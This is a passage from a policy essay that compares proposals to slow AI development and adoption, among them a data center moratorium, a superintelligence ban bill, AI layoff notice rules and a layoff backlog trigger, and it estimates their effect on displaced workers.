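"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter with 1,224 signatories, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). It says society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise AI more closely (quoted in Reece, 2026).

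Granting this request would let governments act sooner if they later decided to slow AI, though it would slow nothing immediately. Suppose they need two years to learn how to check that another country is not secretly training a larger model. If they start in 2026, they can enforce an agreement in 2028, but starting in 2028 would delay enforcement until 2030, when the models may be far more capable.

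Future governments and the people who test AI systems would benefit most. Workers would benefit only if a government later used the tools to slow AI and the slowdown reached their employers. Countries that stayed out of the agreement could keep developing AI at full speed.

### The data center moratorium

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose to limit computing power. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers across the United States, including projects already under way. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or server racks that use especially large amounts of power.

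The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws with a long list of safeguards. Federal officials would have to review and approve AI products before release. The laws would have to give workers a share of the gains from AI, partly through policies to prevent job displacement. New data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could refuse them.

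Existing data centers would keep running, and their owners would decide how to split computing power between training new models and serving customers. If customers paid more, the owners might slow research and keep selling AI to employers. Scarcer computing would probably raise prices and slow adoption somewhat, but not necessarily where AI threatens jobs. Suppose the annual cost of an AI system doubles from $5,000 to $10,000. An employer who uses it to replace a $60,000 clerk still saves $50,000, while a school that values its tutoring at $8,000 gives it up.

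Companies could try to build abroad instead, so the bill would ban exports of chips and computers for AI to countries without comparable laws, which at first would be nearly all of them. It could not stop China from using its own chips. Local moratoriums are much easier to avoid, because a developer can choose another county. More than 100 communities had passed local moratoriums by March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

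### The ban on superintelligence

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

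This pause would mainly give time to the new regulator, and its length would depend on how fast the government could set it up. Congress established the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. If an AI agency took as long, the pause would last three and a half years. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by appointing someone to approve lax rules quickly.

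The bill's effect on existing models depends on its definition of superintelligence. The summary defines it to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Lawyers could argue that some models now on sale already qualify. If a court agreed, the bill would take those models away from employers and reverse some adoption. Otherwise, employers could keep using them throughout the pause.

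American law would not bind Chinese developers. The sponsors want the United States to pursue international agreements and export controls against superintelligence anywhere in the world, but the domestic pause would not depend on whether those efforts succeed.

### Notice, consultation and limits on layoffs

Other proposals apply to employers. Federal law already requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs, and some states now want them to disclose whether AI is the reason. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that California's new rule takes effect in July 2027. The state did not change its 60-day notice period or its penalties, according to the law firm Littler in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so a clerk who loses a job to AI will get an explanation but no additional time.

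The disclosures may help governments more than the workers who receive them. The employer must also notify the state's employment department, local workforce boards and local governments (Amendment's *SB951 California*). The state will publish a quarterly summary, which could show where retraining is most urgent.

But employers may not report accurately. New York began asking employers about AI in 2025, and none cited it in a layoff notice in the first year. From January to November 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI, 21% of all cuts. The two figures cover different places and kinds of layoffs, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Still, the gap suggests that a box on a form is a poor way to measure displacement. A separate California law restricts the use of AI to decide whom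 to fire (Dent (2026), in *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*), which is different from replacing workers with AI.

Consultation can take longer than notice. In Germany, employers with more than 20 workers must consult the elected works council, if there is one, before introducing fundamentally new working methods that could seriously harm staff. The council can also demand compensation for those who lose out. Consultation slows change in one workplace at a time and gives workers a say in how to use the delay, but it does not help people outside the company.

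A limit on mass layoffs, which Dimon has suggested, would give current employees the most time. Suppose AI could do half the work of 1,000 clerks, and 10% of the clerks leave each year. If the company cannot lay anyone off but stops replacing those who leave, it takes about six and a half years to get down to 500 clerks. During that time nobody could get a first job there as a clerk, which would worsen the problem that young workers in AI-exposed occupations already seem to face. A new competitor without any clerks could automate at once, and an international company could move the work abroad.

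Employers are unlikely to slow down without some rule. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that each company keeps all of its savings from automation, while most of the resulting loss in consumer spending falls on its rivals. They recommend a tax on automation.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What goes slower | Who gains time | What ends it | Main ways around it |
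|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei's waiting period** | AI's work on its successors | Safety researchers and evaluators | 60–90 days pass, or more if an agency decides | Foreign development; customers can use the new model immediately |
| **Amodei's capability thresholds** | Training and use of stronger models | Safety researchers and regulators | Safeguards catch up | Foreign development; existing models |
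| **Employees' letter** | Nothing yet | Future governments | No delay to end | Countries that do not take part |
| **Data center moratorium** | Growth in computing power | Legislators and local residents | A law expressly ends it | Foreign chips; existing data centers |
| **Pause in the superintelligence bill** | Advanced AI development | The new regulator | The regulator has rules and reviews in place | Foreign development; probably existing models |
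| **AI layoff notices** | Nothing beyond the existing 60 days | Governments that use the data | No added delay to end | Small layoffs; hiring freezes; false reports |
| **Workplace consultation** | Changes at one employer | Its current staff | Talks finish | New firms; work moved abroad |
| **Limit on mass layoffs** | Displacement | Current employees | The law expires, or enough staff leave | Hiring freezes; new firms; work moved abroad |

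### Days, months and years

A 90-day wait is long for testing an AI model, because evaluators can run thousands of trials in a week and the companies building the models are often only a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling even six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

Sixty or 90 days' notice is short for a worker who has to change jobs. In Levy Yeyati's model, displaced workers take about nine and a half months to retrain and find a new job when there is no queue. Sixty days covers about a fifth of that time, and 90 days covers less than a third. Some occupations take much longer to enter, and a registered nurse usually needs at least two years of training. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that about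 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require credentials or certifications.

Their estimate of how many people will need new jobs within ten years ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly employers adopt automation and how that affects the demand for labor. If faster adoption accounts for even half of that range, it would add 5 million people to the total. Slowing adoption is therefore the more direct way to help workers.

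Laws take longer still. The EU took more than five years to go from proposing the AI Act to enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. Even a legislature acting urgently would probably take nearly two years to hold a citizens' assembly, pass a law and prepare to enforce it. A series of 90-day waits could give Congress that much time only if AI were doing most of the research and companies released many generations of models in the meantime. Eight waits that each caused 81 days of delay would add up to 21 months.

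A short delay can still be useful to regulators. Ninety days is enough time to read a safety assessment, run independent tests or draft emergency guidance, but not to recruit a large staff or pass a major law from scratch.

### Models already on sale

Slowing frontier AI does little at first to reduce job loss from models that employers can already buy. Suppose existing models can do 10% of office work, and a new model could do another 10%. Employers take five years to automate each share, completing 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of it in successive years. The existing models came out a year ago, and the new one is due now. The table compares releasing the new model on time with delaying it by a year.

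| Year | Office work automated, new model on time | Office work automated, new model a year late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | 3% | 5% |
| 5 | 1% | 2% |
| 6 | 0% | 1% |

Two-thirds of the automation that would have happened during the year of delay happens anyway. The delay reduces automation most in the third year, when employers would otherwise have been adopting the new model fastest. It also lowers the peak rate of automation from 6% a year to 5%, which matters if retraining has limited capacity. Slowing frontier AI development in 2027 would therefore mostly protect workers around 2029, so a government that wants to protect workers in 2027 has to slow adoption.

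The lag could shorten, as it partly has in programming. An AI agent that installs itself and learns a company's procedures would spread faster than software that takes years to integrate, so slowing frontier AI development would protect workers sooner.

A pause could also speed up the adoption of existing models. A company may put off an expensive reorganization because it expects a better model in three months. If a law rules out better models for two years, reorganizing around the current one becomes a safer investment. Developers that cannot train new models may have their engineers make existing ones easier to use. These effects would make a frontier pause less useful to workers in its first years, though nobody has measured how large the effects are.

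### Fixed and conditional endings

Developers can wait out a slowdown with a fixed end date. Suppose a law bans larger training runs for two years, and each year researchers find better methods that triple what they can get from the same chips. When the ban ends, they can use both years of improvements at once and get nine times as much from the same chips. Capabilities could then jump, though this would not cause equally sudden job losses where adoption is slow.

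A fixed date does let workers and companies plan. A driver who knows that driverless trucks will arrive in January 2030 can decide whether to retrain or retire. A date that depends on future votes helps her less, even if the delay turns out to be longer.

A conditional moratorium lasts until its conditions are met, so it changes what happens if nobody acts. AI companies can currently keep building if Congress does nothing, but under the data center moratorium, construction would stay stopped. Suppose the ban cost developers $5 billion a month and the required safeguards would cost them $20 billion. Developers would gain from accepting the safeguards if they expected the ban to last more than four months without them. If there were no ban, they would have an incentive to lobby against the same law, because blocking it would save them $20 billion.

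The ban would also give those who benefit from it a reason to block the law. Residents who don't want a data center nearby would prefer to keep the ban, as would companies that already own data centers and can charge more while computing is scarce. Because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, 41 senators can block AI safeguards now and could use the same power to keep a moratorium in force once it began.

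But the moratorium must first pass with the same 60 votes and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. A Congress that could pass it might be able to pass the safeguards directly. The moratorium is most useful if legislators agree that AI should slow down but need more time to settle the details.

The conditions in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill are also a political commitment. The moratorium would end only when a law expressly terminated it, so no official could lift it by declaring the safeguards good enough. But a later majority in Congress could pass such a law without adopting any safeguards, so the bill cannot guarantee them to workers.

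A painful default gives people a reason to reach agreement, but they may still fail, or they may depend on someone else who has no reason to act. In 2011, the US Congress agreed to automatic spending cuts that both parties disliked, to force a committee to reach a budget deal. The committee failed anyway, and the cuts began in March 2013. In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste, and that condition remained unmet almost fifty years later.

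Amodei's capability thresholds avoid the second difficulty, because the company that wants to train a stronger model can improve its own safeguards. No similar condition works as well for displaced workers, because Anthropic cannot license nurses or create jobs in a freight town. If Congress required displaced workers to have new jobs before developers could resume training models, it would punish developers for failures by governments and employers. Developers could meet a requirement to pay into a retraining fund instead, but the money would not ensure that anyone found work.

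### Tying the end to adjustment capacity

A government could also tie a slowdown to how quickly displaced workers find new jobs. A labor agency could divide the number of displaced workers waiting for jobs by the number who found suitable ones in the past year. With 300,000 waiting and 150,000 placements a year, the backlog would be two years. The government could require six months' notice for mass layoffs whenever the backlog exceeded one year, and return to 60 days when it fell below that.

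Such a rule would slow displacement only while workers needed it. Employers could end the longer notice sooner by hiring displaced workers or paying for training that led to jobs. The longer notice could also start automatically, much as American unemployment insurance adds weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment rises above certain levels.

The rule would need better data than governments have. If it counted only layoffs that employers attributed to AI, it would have counted none in New York's first year of notices. An agency could avoid this by counting everyone who lost a job in an AI-exposed occupation, whatever the reason. That count would include people laid off in an ordinary recession, but they compete for the same courses and vacancies.

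The backlog can also shrink because people give up looking for work. If 100,000 of the 300,000 people waiting left the labor force, the measured backlog would fall from two years to 16 months, and the government would relax the rule partly for that reason. It should keep counting people who leave early unless they say they wanted to retire, and check whether those who found work earn close to their old pay. Graduates who never got a first job would need a separate measure.

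Some of the necessary data may soon exist. California's quarterly summaries will start after July 2027. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed a federal law that would require companies to report AI-related layoffs. New York's legislature has passed a bill requiring private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, and it was awaiting the governor's signature in August (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). Employers' reports would still need checking against payroll and tax records, which cover workers after they leave.

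A term tied to the backlog suits adoption much better than frontier development. In the new office model example, a one-year delay brought the most relief in the third year. A government that paused training because the backlog was high in 2027 might protect workers in 2029, after the backlog had cleared, and do little for those waiting in 2027. To use the same measure for frontier development, the government would have to forecast the backlog several years ahead.
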